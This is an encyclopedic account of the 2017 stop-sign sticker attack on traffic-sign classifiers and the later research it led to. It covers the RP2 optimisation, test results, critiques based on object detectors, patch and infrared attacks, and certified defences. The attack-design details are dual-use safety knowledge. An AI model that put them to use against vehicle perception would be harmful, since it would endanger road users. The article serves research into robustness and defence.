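# The Stop-Sign Sticker Attack of Kevin Eykholt and Colleagues and Its Influence on AI Robustness and Vehicle Safety

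## The 2017 experiment with stickers on a stop sign

In the stop-sign sticker attack, an experiment in machine learning security, researchers stuck a few black and white rectangles on a real stop sign and photographed it from a range of positions. An image-recognition model labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45". The researchers included Kevin Eykholt, then a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, Ivan Evtimov, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and colleagues at those two universities, Stony Brook University and the University of California, Berkeley. They released the work in 2017 and published the peer-reviewed account, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The experiment has since become a standard example in writing on AI safety and in arguments about self-driving cars.

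The conference paper lists nine authors, with Eykholt first and a note that he and Evtimov contributed equally. The early preprint, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), lists its eight authors alphabetically, so Evtimov comes first. Citations to "Evtimov et al." and "Eykholt et al." therefore usually refer to the same experiment.

### Adversarial examples, on screen and on paper

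An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The alteration, here the set of stickers, is called the perturbation. The attacker seeks one chosen wrong label in a targeted attack and any wrong label in an untargeted one. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and can calculate how a change to any pixel will affect the output. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and often uses a transfer attack, designing the perturbation on another model in the hope that it also works on the target model.

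Eykholt and his colleagues attacked classifiers, which give one label to an image, in this case a picture already cropped to the sign. An object detector finds and labels the objects in a whole scene. A car's camera system has to find the sign before it can label it, and other software then decides what the car should do. In a blog post from the end of 2017, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues explained that detectors are harder to fool because they process the entire image and can use context, such as the sign's position and orientation in the scene.

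For some years researchers studied adversarial examples only in digital form, feeding the altered pixels straight into the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether altered images would still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They used an office printer and a phone held roughly straight in front of the pages. With their simplest method at its strongest setting, the classifier still mislabeled about two thirds of the photographed images. Their subtler methods were much less effective. One altered each image to push the classifier toward the label it had originally rated least likely. These images cut accuracy to 1% in digital form, but accuracy rose to 60% once they were printed and photographed.

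In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that led face-recognition models to identify the wearer as someone else. A model identified one of the male authors as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs. Faint perturbations tend to be lost in printing. In their measurements, a perturbation spread over a whole face changed each pixel by 1.7 on average, whereas printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. They therefore coloured only the frames, but heavily.

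Both experiments took place indoors, with the camera at a fairly steady distance. A road sign is harder to attack because the distance and angle change as the car approaches, the light varies, and the background is different in every frame. In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues noted that researchers disagreed about whether any perturbation could keep working under those conditions.

Models also make mistakes with no attacker involved. One common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Snow on a sign could cause such a shift if the training photographs showed none. An adversarial example also differs from the training data, but someone has searched for a change that causes an error. Kurakin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these adversarial perturbations cause errors far more often than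 random noise does, even when the noise is much larger.

### How RP2 designs a perturbation

The algorithm behind the stickers has the name Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

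Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. The loss $J$ is a number that shrinks as the classifier's output gets closer to $y^*$. The algorithm starts from some $\delta$ and changes it step by step in a direction that lowers the sum. Finding that direction requires the gradient of $J$, which the algorithm computes using the classifier's parameters, so the attacker needs white-box access.

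The term $\lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p$ penalizes large perturbations. Without it, the best solution might be to repaint the whole sign, which people would notice. But a perturbation can also be too small, because a camera forty feet away will not register faint changes of shade. The weight $\lambda$ balances these two concerns. Eykholt and colleagues raised it when they attacked a Right Turn sign and wanted the change to stay faint.

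$M_x$ is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros laid over the image that removes the perturbation wherever it is zero. Digital attacks usually alter the background as well as the object, which isn't possible on a street, so the mask has to be zero everywhere outside the sign. It can also be zero over most of the sign itself, and Eykholt and his colleagues used this for camouflage. One mask was shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE", so the sign looked like common graffiti. Another consisted of a few rectangles that might pass for abstract street art. The stickers' disguise comes more from the shape of the mask than from the size penalty, since solid black and white blocks are easy to see.

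Evtimov and colleagues chose where to place the rectangles by first running the algorithm with a mask that covered the entire octagon. For this run, they switched the size penalty to the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), which tends to leave most pixels unchanged. The remaining changes clustered in the few small regions that most affected the classifier's output. They drew their rectangles over those regions and ran the algorithm again. They suspected that the graffiti did less well because its letters fell partly on areas that had little influence on the label.

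NPS is the non-printability score, which RP2 takes from Sharif and colleagues. A printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can. For each colour in the perturbation, the score multiplies together that colour's distances from every colour on a list of printable ones, then adds up the products. The product is zero for a colour on the list, because one of its distances is zero, and large for a colour far from everything on the list. Keeping the total low steers the design towards colours that will print as intended.

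The last term accounts for movement and changes in light. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pictures from a collection $X^V$, which contains real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, along with synthetic variations such as changed crops and brightness. The preprint reports using 34 photographs. A perturbation that works in only one picture scores badly on average, so the algorithm has to find one that works in most of them. If the sign leans or shrinks in picture $i$, the function $T_i$ makes the perturbation lean or shrink with it, as a sticker would. Sharif and colleagues had already optimised one pair of frames over many photographs of a face. RP2 extends the idea to the much wider range of views that a driver gets.

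The published success rates depended partly on manual adjustments made after the algorithm had finished. Evtimov and colleagues printed the design at full size, cut out the stickers, and used the rest of the sheet as a stencil to place them. White printed on ordinary paper did not look fully white on camera, so they switched to photo paper. Shrinking a photograph to the classifier's input size also blended the edges of the stickers into the surrounding red, so they made the stickers larger than the algorithm had specified.

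### The tests and their results

No public classifier for US road signs was available to attack, so Eykholt and his colleagues trained one. LISA-CNN is a small neural network trained on LISA, a collection of US traffic sign images. It takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, covers the 17 most common of LISA's 47 sign types, and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. For a second target, GTSRB-CNN, the researchers trained a stronger published design on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They replaced the German stop signs in the dataset with US ones because they had no German stop sign to put stickers on. GTSRB-CNN correctly labelled 95.7% of its test images and 99.4% of 181 stop sign photographs that the researchers had taken.

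Eykholt and colleagues said the field had no standard way to test physical attacks, and proposed a two-stage method. The stationary or "lab" stage used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and from straight ahead to 60 degrees off to the side, with most of the angles at close range. For the drive-by stage, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, and drove towards it in a straight line at 0 to 20 miles per hour. They then classified every tenth frame. They did the drives in a mostly empty parking lot, where a member of the team held up the sign.

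The table gives the targeted success rates. "Poster" means a full-size printed sign with a faint perturbation, laid over the real one.

| Perturbation | Classifier | Target label | Lab images | Drive-by frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poster over stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers on stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | not tested |
| Abstract-art stickers on stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
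| Abstract-art stickers on stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster over Right Turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.33% | not tested |

Eykholt and colleagues designed a new set of stickers for GTSRB-CNN, using that classifier. The two rows of abstract-art results therefore show that the same method worked on each classifier, but they are not evidence that one set of stickers would work on both.

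To count as a success, a photograph has to meet two conditions. The classifier must give the stickered sign the target label, and it must have labelled the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. In symbols, with $c^{d,g}$ for the clean photograph at distance $d$ and angle $g$, $A(c^{d,g})$ for the stickered one, and $y$ for the true label, the rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(A(c^{d,g})) = y^* \;\wedge\; f_\theta(c^{d,g}) = y\}}{\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(c^{d,g}) = y\}}$$

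where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it does not. The second condition keeps the attacker from taking credit for mistakes that the classifier would have made anyway.

The success rate for GTSRB-CNN counts each of the 15 settings once. The classifier labeled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 80" at 12 of them, or 80%. It correctly labeled the sign "Stop" at 10 feet and 15 degrees and at 15 feet and 15 degrees. At 5 feet and 45 degrees it labeled the sign "Keep Right", which counts as a failure for the targeted attack. An untargeted attack needs only a wrong label, so by that standard the stickers worked at 13 of the 15 settings.

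The same classifier misread only one of 181 clean photographs of stop signs, an accuracy of 99.4%, but with the stickers on, it was right in only two of 15. Its accuracy on clean photographs gave no warning of this, and testing it on more of them would not have helped. A clean test set measures how often a model errs on pictures that nobody chose to make it err. Inputs that cause errors can be so rare among such pictures that accuracy is close to 100%, yet an attacker who has the model's parameters can still find one and reproduce it at an intersection.

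The lab percentages are based on so few photographs that each one changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. They also don't show how narrowly some of the attacks succeeded. The abstract-art stickers fooled LISA-CNN every time, but at 5 feet and 45 degrees the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. Its average confidence in "Stop" for a clean sign was 0.968. With the poster on the Right Turn sign, confidence in the target label never exceeded 0.52. GTSRB-CNN usually gave its wrong answer a high confidence, at least 0.95 in every successful test from 15 feet outwards.

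The stickers failed only close to the sign, which favours the attacker. The graffiti stickers failed five times, all at 5 or 10 feet, and worked at every setting from 15 feet outwards. In the drive-by videos, Evtimov and colleagues traced the failures of the abstract-art stickers to frames taken within about 5 feet of the sign. They pointed out that a car that close could no longer stop in time. They also expected a real vehicle to classify only some of the frames and take a majority vote. The attack succeeded in 84.8% or 87.5% of frames, which would be enough for a clear majority, but they did not build the voting step.

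To check that the method worked on more than road signs, Eykholt and colleagues also designed stickers to fool Inception-v3, a widely used general-purpose image classifier. With stickers on them, a microwave oven was labelled as a phone in 90% of the photographs and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4%.

### Limits of the experiment

Eykholt and his colleagues had white-box access to the models they attacked, meaning that they knew the models' parameters. They argued that an attacker without this access can often probe a system and build a similar model from its outputs, and that defenders should plan for the strongest opponent. But they left open whether a physical attack would work without white-box access. Eykholt later had doubts about using white-box tests to judge defences. In *Revisiting the adversarial machine learning threat landscape*, a talk from his time at IBM Research, he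 argued that researchers should test defences against black-box attacks instead.

The researchers had also trained both classifiers themselves. LISA-CNN was fairly weak, misclassifying 9% of clean test images, so the result on GTSRB-CNN carries more weight. Still, both were research models rather than manufacturers' products.

The results depended partly on how the photographs were cropped. In the main tests, the researchers cropped each photograph to the sign by hand, so that it was framed like the pictures used to design the attack. When they repeated the abstract-art test with a pseudo-random crop that kept at least most of the sign in view, targeted success fell to about 70% against LISA-CNN and about 60% against GTSRB-CNN. Untargeted success was still 90% and 100%, respectively. With looser crops, the attacker had less control over which wrong label the classifier gave, but the classifier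 still seldom gave the right one. In a car, a detector rather than a person has to find the sign first, and critics soon objected that the stickered signs did not fool standard detectors.

Eykholt and his colleagues let the lighting vary but did not control it, and they tested the attack only with an unobstructed view of the sign. They assumed that passers-by would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism, which seems plausible for the graffiti, but they did not test this with human observers.

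In the drive-by test, a person drove a car carrying a phone, and the team ran the classifier separately on the recorded frames. No self-driving car took part in the experiment. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, quoted the team's own list of questions and answers, in which they warned that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". Some later summaries were less precise, including some by people connected to the work. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, two of whose members were co-authors, wrote in December 2017 that the team had tested whether an altered sign could mislead the computer of an autonomous vehicle. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Disrupting Machine Learning* (2021), Evtimov credits the work with demonstrating that an attacker can cause dangerous behaviour by changing how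 physical objects look. The team had measured only the label that a classifier gave to a cropped picture. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) produced the first large-scale measurement on commercial sign-recognition systems seven years after the preprint.

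## From cropped signs to whole scenes, 2017 to 2026

The main critics of the stop-sign work were Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth, computer vision researchers at the University of Illinois. They had been altering stop signs themselves, with little success. In July 2017, shortly before the sticker preprint came out, they argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such signs posed little danger to self-driving cars. They reasoned that a camera in a moving car views a sign from many distances and angles, and a perturbation that works from one position tends to fail from others. A car that took a majority vote over successive frames would still recognize the sign.

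Lu and colleagues tested this by altering photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printing them on ordinary paper and photographing the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then ran YOLO, a widely used object detector, on the photographs. With one attack designed against YOLO, the detector found the altered signs 45% as often as the clean ones at 0.5 metres, but 96% as often at 1.5 metres, because the pattern was too fine for the camera to capture from farther away. One of the attacks designed against a sign classifier produced coarser patterns and worked better at the longer distance. YOLO found those signs 70% as often as clean ones at 0.5 metres, but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works best at one distance and gets weaker at others. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the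 windshield. YOLO mislabelled an altered sign in only two frames, as a sports ball.

The print test had a weak baseline, since YOLO found only 65% of the clean prints at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres. More importantly, unlike RP2, none of the three attacks averaged over different views of the sign. Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could make a perturbation that worked from most positions. If no one could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

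### Running detectors on the stickered signs

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) disputed that the sticker preprint had answered that question, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two off-the-shelf detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, on the sticker team's own images and videos. Faster R-CNN proposes regions of the scene that may contain an object and then classifies each region. YOLO divides the scene into a grid and predicts boxes and labels for every cell in a single pass. Both detectors found the altered sign in every still image. In the videos, they found signs with posters or stickers about as well as they found real ones. The sticker team then supplied the videos at full resolution, and YOLO did better still. Lu and colleagues published no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need significance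 testing.

Lu and colleagues began their explanation with the cropping. Cropping a photograph closely around the sign and resizing it to a standard size makes a sign at 40 feet look much like one at 5 feet, apart from the blur, and removes most of the slant. The stickers may therefore never have been exposed to the changes of scale and angle that they seemed to withstand. Lu and colleagues found this easier to believe than the alternative, that the classifier's errors happened to be consistent across a range of distances and angles.

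They also objected to the size of the classifier's input. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture cropped to the sign, nearly every pixel is evidence of a stop sign, and an attacker may need to corrupt only a few of them. Each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. A detector also has to place its own box, and does so imprecisely. Researchers commonly count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A sticker would therefore appear at varying positions and sizes within the box and would have to work in all of them. YOLO also uses pixels outside the box, which show surroundings that the cropping had removed.

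The October test showed only that these stickers would not hide a stop sign from these two detectors. The sticker team had designed them on a small sign classifier, so running them on YOLO was a transfer attack against a very different kind of model. Its failure is little evidence about how stickers designed for a detector would perform. Neither detector could have made the original mistake of labelling a stop sign "Speed Limit 45", because both had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, notes that the stop sign is the only kind of traffic sign a detector trained on COCO can recognize.

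The cropping objection is only partly right. The stickers still produced wrong labels when Eykholt and colleagues tested looser crops, so imprecise boxes alone would probably not have stopped the attack. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

### Signs designed to fool detectors

Both groups produced one in December 2017. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, searched for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across frames from videos of approaching signs. When they inserted three such patterns digitally into video frames, the detector found the sign in 12 of 260 frames, compared with all 260 for the clean sign. The patterns did much worse when printed and stuck to a real sign, where two of the three made little difference. With the third,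 which had by far the most extreme colours, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 37% of frames, against 74% for a smaller, unaltered sign nearby. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that poor contrast with the trees behind the sign may have helped the attack in one sequence. When they confined the pattern to a small region, as a sticker would, it worked only occasionally and only from far away. They suggested that having to predict boxes gives a detector some natural protection.

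That same month, the sticker team reported results that contradicted the finding about small regions. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) presented a video in which two coloured rectangles on a real stop sign kept YOLO v2 from detecting it until the camera was close. The note didn't include success rates or the algorithm, but *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave both.

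The 2018 paper keeps the outline of RP2 and changes three parts. The original algorithm pushed a single output, the label of a cropped picture, towards a chosen target. YOLO v2 divides the scene into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, which makes 1,805 boxes, any one of which might report the sign. The new loss is the highest stop-sign probability found in any of them:

$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{s\in S^2,\; b\in B} P\big(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

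Here $x$ is the scene, $y$ is the label "stop sign", $s$ is a grid cell, $b$ is a box, and $P$ gives the probability of $y$ for that box from the detector's output $f_\theta(x)$. If the algorithm pushes this maximum below the detection threshold, no box reports a stop sign. This is a hiding attack, which makes the system miss a real sign rather than give it a wrong label of the attacker's choice.

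The researchers' early perturbations stopped working as soon as the sign moved from its original position in the picture, so they had the algorithm place and rotate the sign at random in every round. Their introduction also lists simulated changes of size and perspective, but their description of the method covers only rotation and position. The original penalty, on the size of the perturbation, had produced speckled patterns that worked less well as the camera moved away, so they replaced it with a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

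Eykholt and colleagues filmed each sign from 30 feet away until it left the camera's view. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector failed to detect a stop sign. They designed the perturbations using YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure how well the attack transfers to another detector.

| Detector | Perturbation | Lab | Outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2 | Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% |
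| YOLO v2 | Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster over the whole sign | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These rates are slightly more favorable to the attacker than the 2017 rates because they count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. There were probably few such frames within 30 feet. The detection threshold matters more, because Faster R-CNN ran at its default of 80%, so a sign it scored at 75% counted as missed.

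Even so, the YOLO results counter the central claim of the October 2017 paper. They show that a physical pattern of just two stickers can fool a detector that places its own boxes and processes the whole scene. They also counter the July paper's argument about majority votes, at least for YOLO v2 at short range, since the detector missed the sign in most frames even outdoors. Eykholt and colleagues cite the July paper but not the October one, and they don't defend the cropping in the original experiment. The October finding about the original stickers still stands, because the 2018 attack needed new ones.

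Several of Lu's doubts also remain. Outdoors, Faster R-CNN found the stickered sign in about four frames out of five, so an attacker who guessed the wrong detector would mostly have failed. Nobody had tested the new signs beyond 30 feet, and Eykholt and colleagues noticed that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could wipe out the details the attack relied on. They also said they had attacked the detector in isolation, and that the attack's effect on a complete vehicle system was unknown.

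The same paper reports early results for an appearing attack, which makes a system detect a sign that is not there. With several copies of a printed sticker on a cupboard or an office wall, YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The camera was never more than 10 feet away.

### Objects, patches and posters

Later writers sometimes present the stop sign as the origin of all physical attacks, but some of the best-known examples came from a separate line of work. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, started from the same difficulty that Lu had pointed out, that ordinary adversarial examples break when the viewpoint changes. Their solution is called Expectation Over Transformation, or EOT. To alter the surface colouring $x$ of an object, the algorithm looks for a new colouring $x'$ that maximizes

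$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

Each $t$ is a random transformation that turns the colouring into a picture of the object, with its own pose, lighting, camera noise and printing error. The first part rewards a high probability for the target label $y_t$. The second part penalizes visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences. The algorithm keeps drawing new transformations, so the colouring has to work on average over all of them.

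The researchers used this method to 3D-print a turtle designed to make the classifier Inception-v3 label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and recognized a turtle twice. A printed baseball was labeled "espresso", as intended, in 59 out of 100. Both tasks were simpler than attacking a road sign, because the objects only had to fool a classifier and the simulated camera stayed at a nearly constant distance.

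EOT and RP2 both average over views, but neither came from the other. Athalye and colleagues describe the sticker work as concurrent and criticize RP2 for needing a large set of photographs for every object and having no clear extension to three dimensions. Eykholt and colleagues replied that purely simulated transformations can miss subtleties of the physical world. But when they attacked detectors, they also relied on simulation, because it was simpler than fitting stickers to photographs.

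The adversarial patch belongs to the EOT line. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on altering an object at all. They designed a printed pattern that an attacker could put anywhere in a scene, without knowing what else would be in it. Their objective is the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T,\; l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into a background image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the target label. Averaging over backgrounds as well as viewpoints is what makes the patch universal. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch lying on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99%. The patch also had some effect on a phone app that the researchers had not designed it for, but only when it filled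 a good part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues mentioned the stickers as related work and built on Athalye's method. They thought the patch exploits a constraint specific to classifiers, which must give one label to a picture that may contain several things. They expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch was and to treat the rest of the scene as before. If so, a toaster patch beside a stop sign would not hide the sign. The sticker team later modelled their appearing attack on the patch.

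*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) combined the two lines of work in posters that attacked detectors. It applied EOT to Faster R-CNN and took its indoor test, with 15 combinations of distance and angle, from the sticker paper. Faster R-CNN may cover one sign with many overlapping proposed regions, so the attack averaged the loss over all of them. It changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering. Unlike the 2018 hiding attack, it could target a chosen label. A poster designed to make the detector report a person did so at 13 of the 15 positions.

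They then drove towards the poster from about 200 feet, with a real stop sign standing beside it. Over 405 frames, Faster R-CNN detected the real sign every time and the altered one once. It labelled the altered sign a person in 190 frames and missed it in the other 214. Chen and colleagues counted any detection with at least 30% confidence, which made the test harder for the attacker than the default threshold would have. Because the detector found the real sign in every frame, distance alone can't explain why it failed on the altered one. Of all the early experiments, this one meets Lu's objections most fully, because it used a detector, a moving car, a long approach and a control.

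The attacker still had to know the model. When Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on the photographs of their untargeted poster, six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" poster transferred better, but results varied widely, with one detector finding the stop sign in only one photograph and another finding it in all 15. Chen and colleagues also doubted that a real car would use a general-purpose detector like the one they attacked, since a car has little need to detect objects such as sports balls.

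### Attacks published in 2025

More recent work has focused on making attacks harder for people to notice. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected patterns of near-infrared light onto road signs. People cannot see this light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it. The equipment cost less than $50. The attack is black-box, using only the probabilities a model returns, and it uses EOT to handle changes in viewpoint.

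One of their tests repeats the 2017 task of making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. From a moving car, the attack succeeded in 96.3% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h. A separate hiding attack on a detector succeeded in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7% at 30 km/h. These rates are higher than the 2018 outdoor figures for stickers and were measured at greater speed, but the models and conditions differ too much for a direct comparison.

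The attack depends heavily on the light. The physical tests were done at around 1,000 lux, roughly the level of an overcast day and far below full sunshine. In simulation, the attack made a German-sign classifier label stop signs as speed limits about 76% of the time in near darkness and about 70% at 2,000 lux, and the rate fell further as the scene got brighter. Zimmer and colleagues say that many cars have cameras without infrared filters, and they reported their findings to Tesla, Mercedes and Mobileye. But their tests used separate camera modules and research models. One classifier in their digital tests was LISA-CNN, the small network that the sticker team had attacked eight years earlier.

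Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, still used printed patterns but moved them to the rim of the sign. They argue that stickers covering a number or a word are easy to notice because drivers look there first. Their patches follow the sign's outline and take up less than a tenth of the image on average, and the design process penalizes colours and textures that stand out from the sign. They attacked four classifiers trained on Chinese road signs and report success rates of up to 90%.

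For the physical test, they printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from various distances and angles, and cropped the photographs before passing them to the classifiers. Zimmer and colleagues also scored cropped frames in their driving tests. Lu's objection from October 2017 therefore still applies to much of this work, because a high success rate on cropped signs does not show whether a detector that must first find the sign would make the same mistake.

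## Defences against stickers and patches, 2018 to 2026

Early work on protecting classifiers mostly assumed an attacker who changes every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see. In adversarial training, the most effective method against such attacks in practice, developers attack their own model throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. They look for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize

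$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss on the true label $y$, and $\epsilon$ is the most that the attacker may change any one pixel. Typical values of $\epsilon$ are 4 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Another method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the label that the classifier gives most often.

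A sticker breaks the assumption behind both methods because it leaves most of the sign untouched and changes a few regions by far more than 8. A black sticker on white lettering can shift a pixel by nearly the whole scale. Raising $\epsilon$ doesn't solve the problem, because it lets the attacker make large changes everywhere, leaving the classifier little to learn from. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that with $\epsilon$ at 32 the classifier misclassified more than 90% of clean stop signs.

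In a test of the usual defences on 40 stop signs from LISA, with the stickers added digitally, the best adversarially trained classifier recognized fewer than half of the signs under the stronger attacks, and the best smoothed one recognized slightly more than 60%. The same kinds of classifier held up much better against the small changes that their training had covered.

### Training on rectangles

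Wu and colleagues kept the formula but changed the attack in it. Their attacker places one rectangle anywhere in the picture and fills it with any pattern. Optimizing a pattern for every position would take too long, so they first slide a grey rectangle across the picture to find where it does the most damage, then optimize the pattern only there. A faster version tries only the ten most promising positions. For road signs, they used squares of 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of the image.

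With this training, the classifier recognized over 90% of the stickered stop signs, or about 85% with the faster search. It still recognized every clean stop sign, but its accuracy across all 16 sign types was about 95%, down from the original classifier's 98.7%. The result is encouraging because the classifier had trained on single rectangles, while the attack used several stickers. However, each sign in the test counts for 2.5 percentage points, and nobody printed or photographed the stickers.

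Sticker attacks work better when the attacker chooses the positions more carefully. *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024) extended RP2, the sticker team's algorithm, to place four square stickers where each would do the most damage. On a set of seven European sign types, a classifier with occlusion training scored 95.8% on clean images and 67.5% with the four stickers, which together covered about 5% of the image.

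### A guarantee by voting

Occlusion training offers no proof of robustness, and a defence that has survived known attacks may fail against a new one. One new attack had already cut a published patch defence's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to 14%. A certified defence proves, for a given picture, that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. Its certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and with such a proof.

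Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, obtain the proof by counting votes. Their classifier labels the image from one narrow vertical band at a time, with everything else blanked out, and each label counts as a vote. The band moves one pixel to the right after each vote until it has started at every column. Bands that run off the right edge continue from the left. The label with the most votes is the final prediction.

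A picture 32 pixels wide has 32 overlapping bands, each 4 pixels wide. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most $5+4-1=8$ of them. The other 24 contain no altered pixels, so their votes can't change. At worst, the attacker switches all eight affected votes from the correct label to the runner-up. The correct label then loses eight votes and the runner-up gains eight, so the lead shrinks by 16. A lead of more than 16 votes is therefore safe, whatever the attacker prints on the patch. If the correct label starts with 25 votes and the runner-up with 7, the patch can reduce the result to 17 against 15, and the correct label still wins.

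In general, for a patch $m$ pixels wide and bands $s$ pixels wide, label $c$ is safe if

$$n_c \;\ge\; \max_{c'\neq c}\big[n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}\{c>c'\}\big]+2(m+s-1)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for $c$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ deals with ties, which go to the label with the lower number. A lead of exactly 16 is enough if the correct label has the lower number, and otherwise it must be 17.

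The proof covers only one patch. An attacker could instead use two stickers of the same width, with at least three columns between them so that no band touches both. Together they would touch 16 bands, enough to force a tie at 16 votes each even if all 32 bands originally voted for "stop". A third sticker would give the attacker a majority. Only columns matter in this count, so stickers stacked within the same five columns would do no more harm than one. But the abstract-art design of 2017 used several rectangles, and a certificate against one small patch gives no assurance against an attacker who can spread them out. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against multiple patches, objects more broadly that such guarantees rest on assumptions about patch size and placement that do not always hold in practice.

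Even against one patch, the guarantee reduced accuracy, because a classifier that sees only a thin strip of a photograph often can't tell what the photograph shows. The example uses the settings that worked best on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of its test pictures, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. On ImageNet, against a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, they certified 13.9%, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

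### Masking the picture twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides a small part of the picture at a time instead of most of it, and works with any classifier. It uses a grid of square masks, spaced so that at least one completely covers a patch of the stated size, wherever it is. The classifier labels the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer. If they disagree, the defence takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second mask in every position. A minority label that stays the same under every second mask becomes the answer. If none does, the answer is the majority label.

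The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, the first mask hides it in one copy, making that copy identical to a masked clean picture. Its label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. A copy with a wrong label must still show some of the patch, and one of the second masks will hide it and restore the correct label, so a wrong label can never pass the second round.

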